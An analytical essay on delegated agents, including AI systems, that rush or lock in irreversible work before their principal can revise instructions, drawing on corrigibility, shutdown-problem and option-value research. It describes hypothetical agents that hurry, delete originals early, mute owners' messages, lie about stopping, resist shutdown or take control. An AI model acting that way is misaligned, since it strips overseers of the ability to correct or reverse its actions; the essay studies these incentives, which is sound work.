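# Agents that hurry or lock in work before their principal can change its mind

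## Delegated work and instructions that may be revised

People who delegate work often change their minds before it is finished. A client alters the plans of a half-built house, or a newly elected government cancels its predecessor's programme. Whoever is doing the work can often see the change coming. If they care more about the original instruction than about what the client will want by the end, they have a reason to finish early or to make the work hard to undo. The same applies to an AI system doing a long task for a user. The problem has no settled name, and parts of it are studied separately in economics, law and research on whether AI systems will accept correction.

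Suppose the owner of a company tells an agent to convert the company's archive to a new file format and delete the originals. A careful conversion, in which the agent compares every new file with the old one, takes ten days. A quick conversion skips the comparison and takes five, but it damages some files in ways that nobody will notice for months. Midway through, the owner may have second thoughts, perhaps because a lawyer points out that a court could ask for the originals. The owner can act on that advice only if the agent hasn't already deleted the originals.

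### The parties and what they value

The *principal* is the person or body that gives the instruction and may revise it. The *agent* is whoever carries it out, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system. Economists use the same terms for a company and its employee, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper on when a robot would let a human switch it off, compares the human to the company and the robot to the employee.

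The usual worry about agents is selfishness. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chief executive who makes decisions for personal benefit at the shareholders' expense, and divides the traditional remedies into rewards and penalties. The archive problem can arise even when the agent wants nothing for itself. The agent may cause trouble only because it stays loyal to what the owner said on Monday, when the owner has changed their mind by Thursday.

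A *revision* is any later change to the instruction, including cancellation and shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a reason to group these together. Shutting an agent down amounts to giving it the new goal of shutting down immediately, and giving it a new goal amounts to shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. The *revision hazard*, *h*, is the chance that a revision arrives at a given step of work if none has arrived before. If *h* is 5 percent per day, the ten-day conversion has about a 60 percent chance of finishing without a revision, and the five-day conversion about 77 percent.

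How much that difference matters depends on what the agent values. A *fixed-goal agent* values completing the original instruction, even if the principal later stops wanting it. A *deferring agent* values what the principal will turn out to want, and treats a revision as information about it. If the owner cancels on day four, the fixed-goal agent loses something it values, while the deferring agent learns that it was doing the wrong job. The deferring agent is based on the setting of *The Off-Switch Game*, where the robot tries to maximise a reward that it cannot observe and is unsure about. In both definitions, "values" describes how an agent ranks outcomes when it chooses, and implies nothing about feelings. Real agents, especially humans, are usually a mixture of the two.

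### Four responses to an expected revision

An agent that sees a revision coming can respond in four ways:

- It can carry on at its normal pace. It takes the ten days, compares every file, and deletes the originals at the end.
- It can hurry, which means choosing a faster or earlier course than it would choose if no revision could come. It drops the comparison and finishes on day five.
- It can lock in the work, ordering or shaping it so that cancelling or undoing it costs the principal more. The owner never said when to delete the originals, so the agent deletes each folder's originals as soon as it has converted that folder. By the end of day four, even at the careful pace, two fifths of the archive exists only in the new format.
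- It can interfere, acting to prevent, delay or influence the revision itself. It mutes the owner's messages, say, or tells the owner falsely that stopping now would corrupt everything.

Interference, lock-in and hurrying can overlap. An agent that hurries reaches the deletion sooner, so haste can cause lock-in that nobody planned. The owner could object to the lie or sabotage in interference, and to the way lock-in exploits a gap in the instruction, but hurrying may look like good service.

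### The argument from goal preservation

The idea that an agent has reason to protect its goal from change is older than today's AI agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would develop certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteracted them. These include protecting the system's utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it would rank any action that lets this happen very low, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would also resist a milder change, having checkers added to its goal, because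 it would then play less chess.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the point more generally under the heading "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom disliked calling this a "drive", because most people see good reason to file their tax returns but have no drive to do so. An agent might still change its own goals, for example to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, or because storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is worth.

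Bostrom limits his argument to final goals, the things an agent values for their own sake. Agents drop and replace subgoals all the time as they learn more. Bostrom was not writing about delegation, but his argument seems to apply to the fixed-goal agent and largely not to the deferring one. The fixed-goal agent has "convert the archive" as a final goal, while the deferring agent adopted it as a subgoal because the owner seemed to want it, and can give it up as easily as a driver changes route on hearing that the road is closed.

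Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, took the goal-preservation argument as their starting point and asked what an agent without the incentive to resist would look like. They noted that an agent does not escape the incentive by understanding its programmers better. If it maximises one goal and learns that they meant to give it another, it still rates the switch as a loss, by the goal it has. Their word for the property they wanted, *corrigibility*, means cooperating with correction, modification and shutdown by the principal. A corrigible agent, on their definition, does at least four things:

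1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They knew of no design that achieved all this. The one they examined most closely, utility indifference, compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by being stopped, but it did not meet all their conditions.

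The conclusion of the underlying argument is conditional, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses in restating it. A system may have a reason to stay active *if* staying active helps it complete its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a further gap. An agent may have many final goals, which could include respect for human preferences, so showing that avoiding shutdown serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. Nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how much each one weighs. This seems right, and it also applies to the archive case. An agent that cares somewhat about the conversion and a great deal about the owner's wishes would have no reason to hurry to finish before the owner can change the instructions.

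Thorstad also objects that arguments about existential risk must assume agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to catastrophe, although a catastrophe would wreck most of the goals an agent might have. This objection does not apply to ordinary delegated work, where a mistake such as a spoiled archive would wreck very few of those goals. The argument that agents would hurry ordinary work can therefore rest on weaker premises than the argument for alarm about human extinction.

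### Why haste needs no resistance

Omohundro, Bostrom, and Soares and colleagues were concerned with agents that resist change. Their premise also supports the idea that an agent with fixed goals would hurry its work, although this is an inference from their work. A revision threatens such an agent only while work is unfinished, so the agent can either resist the revision or finish the work before it comes.

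Suppose the agent is sure that the owner will cancel on the morning of day seven. By then, the careful conversion would be just over half done, while the quick one would have been finished for more than a day, with the originals deleted. So the agent chooses the quick one. When the cancellation arrives, the agent obeys promptly and without argument, but there is nothing left to stop and the owner has already lost the archive.

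An agent like this could meet all four of Soares and colleagues' conditions. It tolerates shutdown and deceives nobody, the stop button works, and the owner can correct the agent at any time, though no longer the archive. Thorstad's narrower conditions fit this agent even better: shut down on request, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Finishing in half the time could pass for competence. A broader reading of corrigibility, on which an agent must also keep its mistakes easy to fix, would count the early deletion against it. But someone has to write that requirement in, and it is not obvious how. Soares and colleagues raised a version of this difficulty, and left it open, when they asked what shutdown should mean for an agent that has begun to put up a building. The agent could drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby,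 or it could spend days taking down what it had built.

Guidance on AI agents has started to cover their actions as well as the agents themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. An agent that hurries does not tamper with these mechanisms. It only prevents operators from reversing its actions, but reversal is what matters most when an agent has deleted files that have no backup.

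The danger extends beyond paper archives. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, lists erasing a filesystem among the things an AI agent can now do, and a stop that comes too late among the failures for which the law should assign responsibility. Perez also had two language models code reported AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. That figure covers many kinds of harm and does not isolate cases where an agent acted before its principal could change its mind, but it suggests that agents seldom have to resist a stop in practice, because there usually isn't one.

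### Other reasons for speed

Speed alone is poor evidence that an agent is trying to finish before its instructions can be revised. The simplest alternative explanation is a real deadline. If the licence for the old software runs out on Friday, the owner needs the work done in five days, even if some files are damaged. Haste of this kind also reduces accuracy, so a careless answer may just mean that somebody wanted it quickly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes experiments that cut language models off partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. On mathematics and programming problems, the models generally did worse the earlier they were cut off.

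Training can also make an agent fast. A developer who rewards short runs, or penalizes every extra step, should expect the agent to skip the file comparison whether or not the owner might change their mind. An agent may also skip checks because it is running out of room or budget. A language model can process only so much text at once, and users often cap what it may spend.

An agent may also delete another folder after its principal writes "stop" because it has not yet noticed the message, though this looks like defiance. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The screen can change while such an agent is still reasoning about the last screenshot. In one colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch and took 5.8 seconds to issue the click. By then the swatches had rotated, and the click would have landed on orange if a separate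 watching program had not discarded it. An agent with the same delay could carry out an instruction that its principal had withdrawn several seconds earlier.

Agents also misjudge when they are done. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on repairing faulty computer systems. In 1,638 episodes the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these episodes failed. In 340 of the failures, the only fault was that the agent stopped before the system had recovered. This can be explained without supposing that the agent expected its instructions to be revised. On eleven of the twelve tasks that allowed a comparison, agents that declared themselves finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that waited five minutes or more, so speed was not a sign of poor work overall.

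### Testing for the motive

One way to separate these causes is to remove the possibility of revision and see how the agent's pace changes. If the owner makes a binding promise to leave the instruction alone, and the agent believes it and goes back to comparing files, then the agent had been racing the owner. An agent that is short of budget will stay fast. A deferring agent may speed up, since it no longer has a reason to hold off on the deletion.

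*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the test a formal basis. Under its first and simplest definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. For the archive, the outcome to guarantee is that the conversion finishes before any revision. Given that guarantee, the careful route is at least as good for a fixed-goal agent as the quick one, and better if the agent cares about damaged files.

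Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which does not require knowing the agent's goals. The tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

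The test can fail for several reasons. An agent that has seen owners break promises may not believe this one and may keep hurrying. An agent may also have two reasons to hurry, each enough on its own, such as a deadline and an expected cancellation, so removing one changes nothing. The promise may also convey other information. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was, but a naive use of the test would imply that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. A promise not to revise could distort the result in the same way if the agent takes it to mean that the owner is in no rush, so a fair trial has to state the same deadline with and without the promise.

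## How a chance of revision favours speed over care

An agent gains more by hurrying when a revision is likely and when the shortcut does little harm to the work. A formula combines these two factors. Suppose a plan takes T steps and succeeds with probability q if nobody interrupts it, and the revision hazard h is the same at every step. Success is worth 1 to a fixed-goal agent, and everything else is worth 0, including a job the principal stops one step from the end.

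The plan gets through one step without a revision with probability 1 − h, and through all T steps with probability (1 − h)^T. Its value to the agent is therefore

V = q(1 − h)^T

Take an agent with two plans. The careful plan takes ten steps and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while the fast plan takes four steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If h is 1 percent, the careful plan has about a 90 percent chance of escaping revision, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.904, or 0.859. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the ranking changes as the hazard rises:

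| Chance of revision per step | Value of careful plan | Value of fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.800 |
| 1% | 0.859 | 0.768 |
| 2.8% | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| 5% | 0.569 | 0.652 |
| 10% | 0.331 | 0.525 |

The agent switches to the fast plan when h exceeds about 2.8 percent. At that value, (1 − h)^6 equals 0.80/0.95, where 6 is the number of steps the fast plan saves. Over ten steps, a hazard of 2.8 percent adds up to a one in four chance of revision. If the fast plan saved only one step, the agent would not switch to it until h reached about 16 percent.

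At a hazard of 5 percent, the fast plan leaves the principal only a 19 percent chance of revising the instruction in time. The principal also gets worse work, even if they never change their mind, because the agent took the shortcut on the mere chance of a revision.

The formula assumes that a failed job stays failed. If the agent could notice a failure and start again, two attempts at the fast plan would succeed 96 percent of the time in at most eight steps, which beats the careful plan at any hazard. So the trade-off between speed and care matters most for mistakes that nobody notices in time, like the damaged files in the archive.

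### Hazard and impatience

Multiplying a payoff by 1 − h for each step of delay is also the standard way to represent impatience. An agent with a *discount factor* of 0.95 values a reward one step away at 95 percent of the same reward now. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this kind of discounting is mathematically equivalent to a constant risk of dying. The agent values every course of action exactly as a perfectly patient agent would if it had a 5 percent chance of dying at each step. In delegated work, the chance of revision plays the same role as the chance of death.

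*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same equivalence in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. If a process has a constant chance of ending at each step, maximising the discounted value of reaching a target means maximising the chance of getting there before the process ends. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) shows the effect on quality for an agent that earns a reward only for completing a task. Without discounting, the agent picks whatever is most likely to succeed, but discounting may lead it to accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner.

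An observer who sees an agent choose the fast plan therefore can't tell whether it expects a revision or is impatient. Both can also contribute to the choice. If an agent discounts by 1 percent per step and faces a 2 percent chance of revision at each step, either alone might not be enough to make it abandon the careful plan. In this example, together they reduce the value of a payoff by almost 3 percent per step, which is enough to make it switch.

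So far the agent has known the hazard, but an agent that has just started working for someone does not know how often they change their mind. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by Sozou, give a formula for the case where the agent thinks low rates of revision are more likely than high ones and its average estimate is k. The chance of getting through t steps without a revision is then 1/(1 + kt). This chance falls more slowly over long delays than it would at a known rate, because the longer the agent goes without a revision, the more likely it is that the principal rarely makes them.

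With this formula, the agent in the example switches to the fast plan when its average estimate of the revision rate reaches about 3.6 percent, compared with just under 3 percent when the rate is known. If it starts with an estimate of 5 percent, it takes the fast plan. After ten steps without a revision, its estimate falls to 3.3 percent, and it would choose the careful plan for its next job. A principal can therefore get better work by consistently leaving its instructions unchanged.

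Fedus and colleagues tested agents on a similar choice in a simple environment, Pathworld. The agent picks one of several paths, and longer paths give larger rewards but expose it to an unknown risk for more steps. An agent whose discounting matched this uncertainty estimated the value of each path almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single fixed discount factor had errors of at least 0.566. One of them still picked the best path, so an agent can hurry by the right amount even when it badly misjudges how much the risk lowers each path's value.

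### Hurrying as a substitute for interference

An agent could also try to remove the hazard, for example by muting the owner's messages. With no chance of revision, it would use the careful plan, worth 0.95. If the hazard is 5 percent, an agent that can only work carefully has a plan worth 0.569, so it would give up to 0.381 to remove the hazard. An agent that can also hurry has a plan worth 0.652, so it would give up to 0.298.

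Hurrying is therefore a partial substitute for interference. If interfering carries a penalty of 0.33 for the agent, perhaps because the principal might catch it, an agent will hurry if it can and interfere if it can't. A principal who bans shortcuts to protect quality makes interference relatively more attractive, because the agent still has the same reason to fear a revision. The ban has no such effect at hazards below 2.8 percent, where the agent would work carefully anyway. An agent that has removed the hazard will also work slowly and carefully, so such work does not prove that an agent has left the principal's controls alone.

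Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much reward an AI system would give up to remove the risk of being shut down. The system earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs. Humans may shut it down at any step, but it can make a one-time sacrifice of reward to take control and end that risk for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, its future is worth about 50 steps' reward if it stays under human control and 99 if it takes control, so it would give up as much as 49 steps' reward to do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, those values are 9.2 and 9.0. This agent would not take control even if it had to give up nothing else, because doing so uses up a step in which it could have earned a reward. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes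 taking control look better than it would be for most agents.

The link between patience and interference does not depend on this model. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether a human presses their shutdown button. Roughly, the first is that an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome without it, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome with it. An agent will do neither only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

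The second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can discover anywhere from zero to five facts in a short life or in a long one, and for a life of a given length it prefers more facts to fewer. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and cover every pair of options, it can be neutral about at most six of them. (Thornley's proposed remedy, known as POST, gives up the requirement that preferences cover every pair, so that the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths.)

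The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it is going to be shut down at the second step, the most it can get is the 50 facts. It would therefore give up those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 instead.

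The plans in the earlier example follow the same pattern. At a hazard of 5 percent, a perfectly patient agent with both plans available would give up 0.298 to remove the hazard, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would give up only 0.121. But the impatient agent would choose the fast plan even if there were no hazard. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient as a way to keep them from resisting shutdown, and warns that it would make them less useful. In the hazard model, part of that loss is haste. Making an agent less patient gives it less reason to interfere with a revision, but more reason to finish before one arrives.

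Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also care whether it is disobeying someone. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street, but drops it when told to. This is a good objection to applying the theorem to every capable agent. It doesn't apply to the fixed-goal agent, which learns from the request only that it has little time left. Thorstad's agent is closer to a deferring agent, for which a chance of revision can be a reason to wait.

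### More patient agents usually stop later

The switch from careful to fast work does not depend on the particular numbers in the example or on a constant hazard. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) proves that if an agent is willing to wait for a later payoff over an earlier one, any more patient agent will wait too. In the example, the choice is between 0.80 at step four and 0.95 at step ten, and a lower hazard has the same effect as more patience. So an agent that works carefully at one level of hazard will also work carefully when the hazard is lower at every step, even if it varies from step to step.

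An agent that has written a report can check it once, twice or twenty times, and has to decide when to stop. Quah and Strulovici's main theorem shows that a more patient agent stops later, provided that it can stop whenever it likes and that stopping never leaves it with a negative payoff. This holds even when the costs and payoffs along the way are random. They apply the theorem to the search for a job or a house, where each extra day of looking has a cost but may turn up a better offer. Checking a report has the same structure, so an agent that expects a revision should settle for a rougher version. They also show that a more patient agent spends longer trying options with unknown payoffs before it settles for a safe one. By the same reasoning, an agent that fears a revision would do less testing before it commits to a method.

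The theorem fails if finishing is unpleasant. An impatient agent puts off a chore even if it gets worse with time, whereas a patient agent may do it straight away. A student who hates an assignment and thinks the teacher might cancel it has good reason to leave it until the last minute.

Limiting when the agent can stop can also reverse the result. Suppose a project brings a gain in its first year and a larger loss in its second, and the agent must either refuse it or commit to both years. A patient agent refuses, while an impatient one may accept because it gives the later loss less weight. If they could quit after the first year, both would take the gain and leave.

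A third exception arises when the agent can go faster by giving up some reward. Quah and Strulovici describe an agent that moves along a track from 0 to 10. From 0 to 1, it can go slowly and earn a little, or go twice as fast and lose a little. After that it earns a lot until it reaches 10, where every agent stops. A patient agent will rush through the first stretch at a loss because it cares more about later rewards. It therefore reaches the end earlier than an impatient agent, which goes slowly at first to collect the small earnings.

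There is evidence of a similar effect in the use of natural resources. According to *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources*, economists have generally held since the 1970s that a firm will overuse a resource if it might lose ownership of it, but the evidence is mixed. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) represented a chance π of losing the property as a lower discount factor, (1 − π)/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. They built an index of this risk across countries from investment rates and political features, such as the type of government and political violence.

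Bohn and Deacon found that a higher risk of losing ownership went with less forest cover, as the usual view would predict, but also with slower oil exploration and extraction. Their explanation is that clearing a forest takes little more than labour, while an oil producer has to pay for exploration and equipment before it can sell anything. An owner who may lose the field has less reason to make that investment.

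An agent doing delegated work could face the same choice. Suppose it can convert the archive by hand, or put a lot of effort at the start into a tool that makes the rest of the work quick. The formula q(1 − h)^T does not count effort, so it favours the tool whenever the tool saves time overall. If the agent also wants to save effort, a high chance of cancellation might lead it to work by hand, and so finish later than it would if the instruction were certain to stand.

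### When the model does not apply

When the fastest plan is also the most likely to succeed, the agent should choose it whatever the chance of revision. Fedus and colleagues make the same point about discounting, which affects behaviour only when the agent has to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. An experiment that uses an easy task with one obviously best method therefore cannot show whether the agent hurries.

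The agent also has less reason to hurry when it gets value from each part of the work as it goes. Suppose each step of the careful plan contributes a tenth of the plan's value, and each step of the fast plan a quarter. A revision then takes away only the value of the unfinished steps. The agent in the example would keep to the careful plan until the hazard reached about 6 percent per step, rather than 2.8 percent. In Saklakov's model, the rewards continue indefinitely and there is no final task, so the agent cannot escape the hazard by finishing early and can only accept the risk or interfere.

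An agent also gains nothing by finishing early if its principal can undo the work until a fixed date. If the owner keeps the original files and can reject the conversion until the end of the month, the fast and careful plans face the same total chance of revision. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses the equivalent case for discounting. When every attempt runs for the same length of time and the reward comes at the end, discounting reduces all rewards by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. When an attempt can end early, discounting favours a quicker success over an equally likely slower one. The archive's owner can therefore remove the reason to hurry without promising never to change their mind, as long as finishing the work does not end their power to reverse it.

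Haste may itself make a revision more likely, because an owner who sees an agent racing through the archive may worry and step in. Reed and Apaloo address a similar problem in forestry in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, since thinning trees can temporarily raise the risk of fire. A forester can simply add the fire hazard to the discount rate if thinning doesn't affect that hazard, but otherwise has to account for the extra danger from thinning. In the example, if the hazard is 5 percent per step under the careful plan and hurrying raises it above about 8.2 percent, the careful plan becomes the better choice again. The added risk deters haste only if the owner can see how fast the agent is working, so an agent that can hide its pace has less reason to slow down.

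Finally, the agent may know exactly when the revision will come, as when the archive's owner was certain to cancel on day seven. Any plan that finishes before then is equally safe from revision, so the agent has no reason to finish in four steps if it could do a better job in six. If the owner will cancel after step twelve, the agent can use the careful plan. But if the chance of revision is the same at every step, each step the agent saves makes it less likely that a revision will arrive before it finishes.

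## When the same chance of revision is a reason to wait

In the hazard model, every revision leaves the agent worse off because the agent wants the original job done. A deferring agent loses nothing when its principal stops it from doing unwanted work, so a likely revision can make it slow down rather than hurry.

Suppose the archive agent has converted every file and only has to delete the originals. Deletion is worth +10 if the owner will still want it next week, which has a probability of 0.7, and −20 if they won't. Waiting a week costs 1 in storage and reveals which it is. For the deferring agent, the two choices are worth:

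- Deleting now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

So it waits, while the fixed-goal agent deletes at once. The fixed-goal agent values the deletion at 10 whatever the owner comes to think. Deleting now gives it 10, but waiting gives it only 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, because the owner may cancel.

Both agents value waiting at 6 and disagree only about the value of acting. Each extra percentage point in the chance that the owner changes their mind widens this disagreement, adding 0.2 to the deferring agent's reason to wait and 0.1 to the fixed-goal agent's reason to act. The deferring agent deletes at once only if the chance of a change is below 5 percent, because storage then costs more than the risk. With these numbers, an agent with mixed motives would switch from waiting to acting when it gave the original instruction five ninths of the weight.

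### The value of keeping a choice open

The deferring agent's reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions made by people who will know more later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land and two periods. If the planner develops the land in the first period, it stays developed in the second, whereas preserving it lets the planner choose again after learning what each use is worth.

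A planner who preserves the land and expects to learn more can expect, on average, the value of whichever use turns out better, E[max(develop, preserve)]. A planner who ignores the coming information picks the use that looks better on average today, which gives max(E[develop], E[preserve]). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the *option value*, or quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the archive case, the two values are 7 and 1, so the option value is 6, and the deferring agent should wait as long as the loss from waiting is less than 6.

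According to Fisher, this requires both that the decision maker will learn something by waiting and that they are free to postpone. It doesn't require a dislike of risk. The fixed-goal agent is free to postpone, but it would delete the files whatever it learned, so waiting only gives the owner time to cancel.

The argument applies only to steps that the agent can't undo. A deferring agent can convert files as fast as it likes if the originals are safe. If the old disks are failing, it should hurry to copy them, because delay would destroy the owner's options. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for agents built on language models, deferring is worth most before the agent commits itself and less as side effects pile up. For example, if an agent asks for permission after deleting nine tenths of the archive, the owner can save only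 the remaining tenth.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same logic to a robot that a human may want to stop. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U_a, it does not know. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U_a.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U_a, or switches it off, for 0.

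The robot and the human receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action only if it is worth at least 0, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U_a or 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is

Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

This is the option value again, which in the archive example is 7 − 1 = 6 before storage costs. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot almost sure the action is good does at least as well by leaving the off switch alone.

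The result depends on the human's choice being informative. If the robot assumes the off switch is triggered at random, waiting is never better than the better of the other two choices. A deferring agent may therefore hurry too, if the interruption it expects is unrelated to the merits of the work. Suppose the 30 percent is the chance that a hosting company suspends the owner's account, and the week will bring no news about what the owner wants. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 1, or −0.3, and deleting now is worth 1. So to decide whether to wait, a deferring agent has to consider both how likely an interruption is and whether it would be informative.

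*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U_a. If it has other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and decide for itself. An archive agent that could read the lawyer's memo might see no need to leave the decision with the owner.

### Where deference weakens

A robot that is certain of U_a gains nothing from the human's answer, so any chance that the human will get it wrong is a reason not to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U_a follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

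Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow better actions, and this gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

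In the archive case, suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 13e, and the agent should still wait unless the owner is wrong more than 38 percent of the time. But if the agent is 98 percent sure the owner will want the deletion, an error rate of 4 percent is enough to make it act alone, even if the delay does no harm.

As an agent learns, it becomes more confident about what its principal wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot estimated a cook's taste in risotto from pairwise choices between amounts of butter. After thirty choices, its estimate ranked the recipes much as the cook would. The paper also shows that when humans make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell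 and colleagues, 2017), a robot given repeated orders obeyed less often as it learned the human's preferences, until it followed only the orders that were in the human's interest.

That would be fine if the robot's confidence were justified. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more. An archive agent with no notion of legal risk would struggle to understand an order to keep the originals, and might put it down to the person being confused. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, although a robot with a perfect model could do better by sometimes disobeying.

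*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm misplaced confidence can do. Its example agent has a 10 percent chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its model of what the human wants. In half of those cases, the error leads the agent to an outcome worth −50, whatever the human orders. The average loss is 2.5, which exceeds the human's maximum gain of 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding the agent to obey the button raises the expected payoff to 0.9, but only if the agent cannot avoid the situations in which the button works. Otherwise, the faulty agent avoids them and the loss returns. Finishing before anyone can press the button would be one way to do this, though Carey does not discuss haste.

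Lin and colleagues tested how well four language models judged their own uncertainty on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. Irreversible steps often come late in a job, as with the archive.

Asking also has a drawback, which the archive example counts as a loss of 1. Asking once about the whole archive is well worth that loss. If the agent had to ask separately about each of a thousand folders, it would often do better to guess, and an owner who had to answer a thousand questions might as well do the job themselves. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an agent can be too uncertain as well as too confident, and that an underconfident agent is easy to correct but gets little done. The same limit applies to delay. If waiting a week would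 lose more than 6, say because a licence is about to expire, even the deferring agent deletes now.

An agent may also have good reason not to ask when asking is free and the human never errs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example that happens to involve deleting files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

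| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI loses a little when legacy code runs on version 2.0, but it gains more on version 1.0, where the human would have refused.

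The obvious remedy is for the AI to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But in some cases, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication means that the AI defers less under the best policy.

### Corrections and changes of preference

The owner who hears from a lawyer still has the same aims. They already wanted to avoid trouble on Monday, and have since learned that deleting the originals could cause it. Their Thursday instruction therefore reflects those aims better than their Monday one did. An agent trying to serve the owner's original aims, rather than follow their original words, would also wait for the Thursday instruction.

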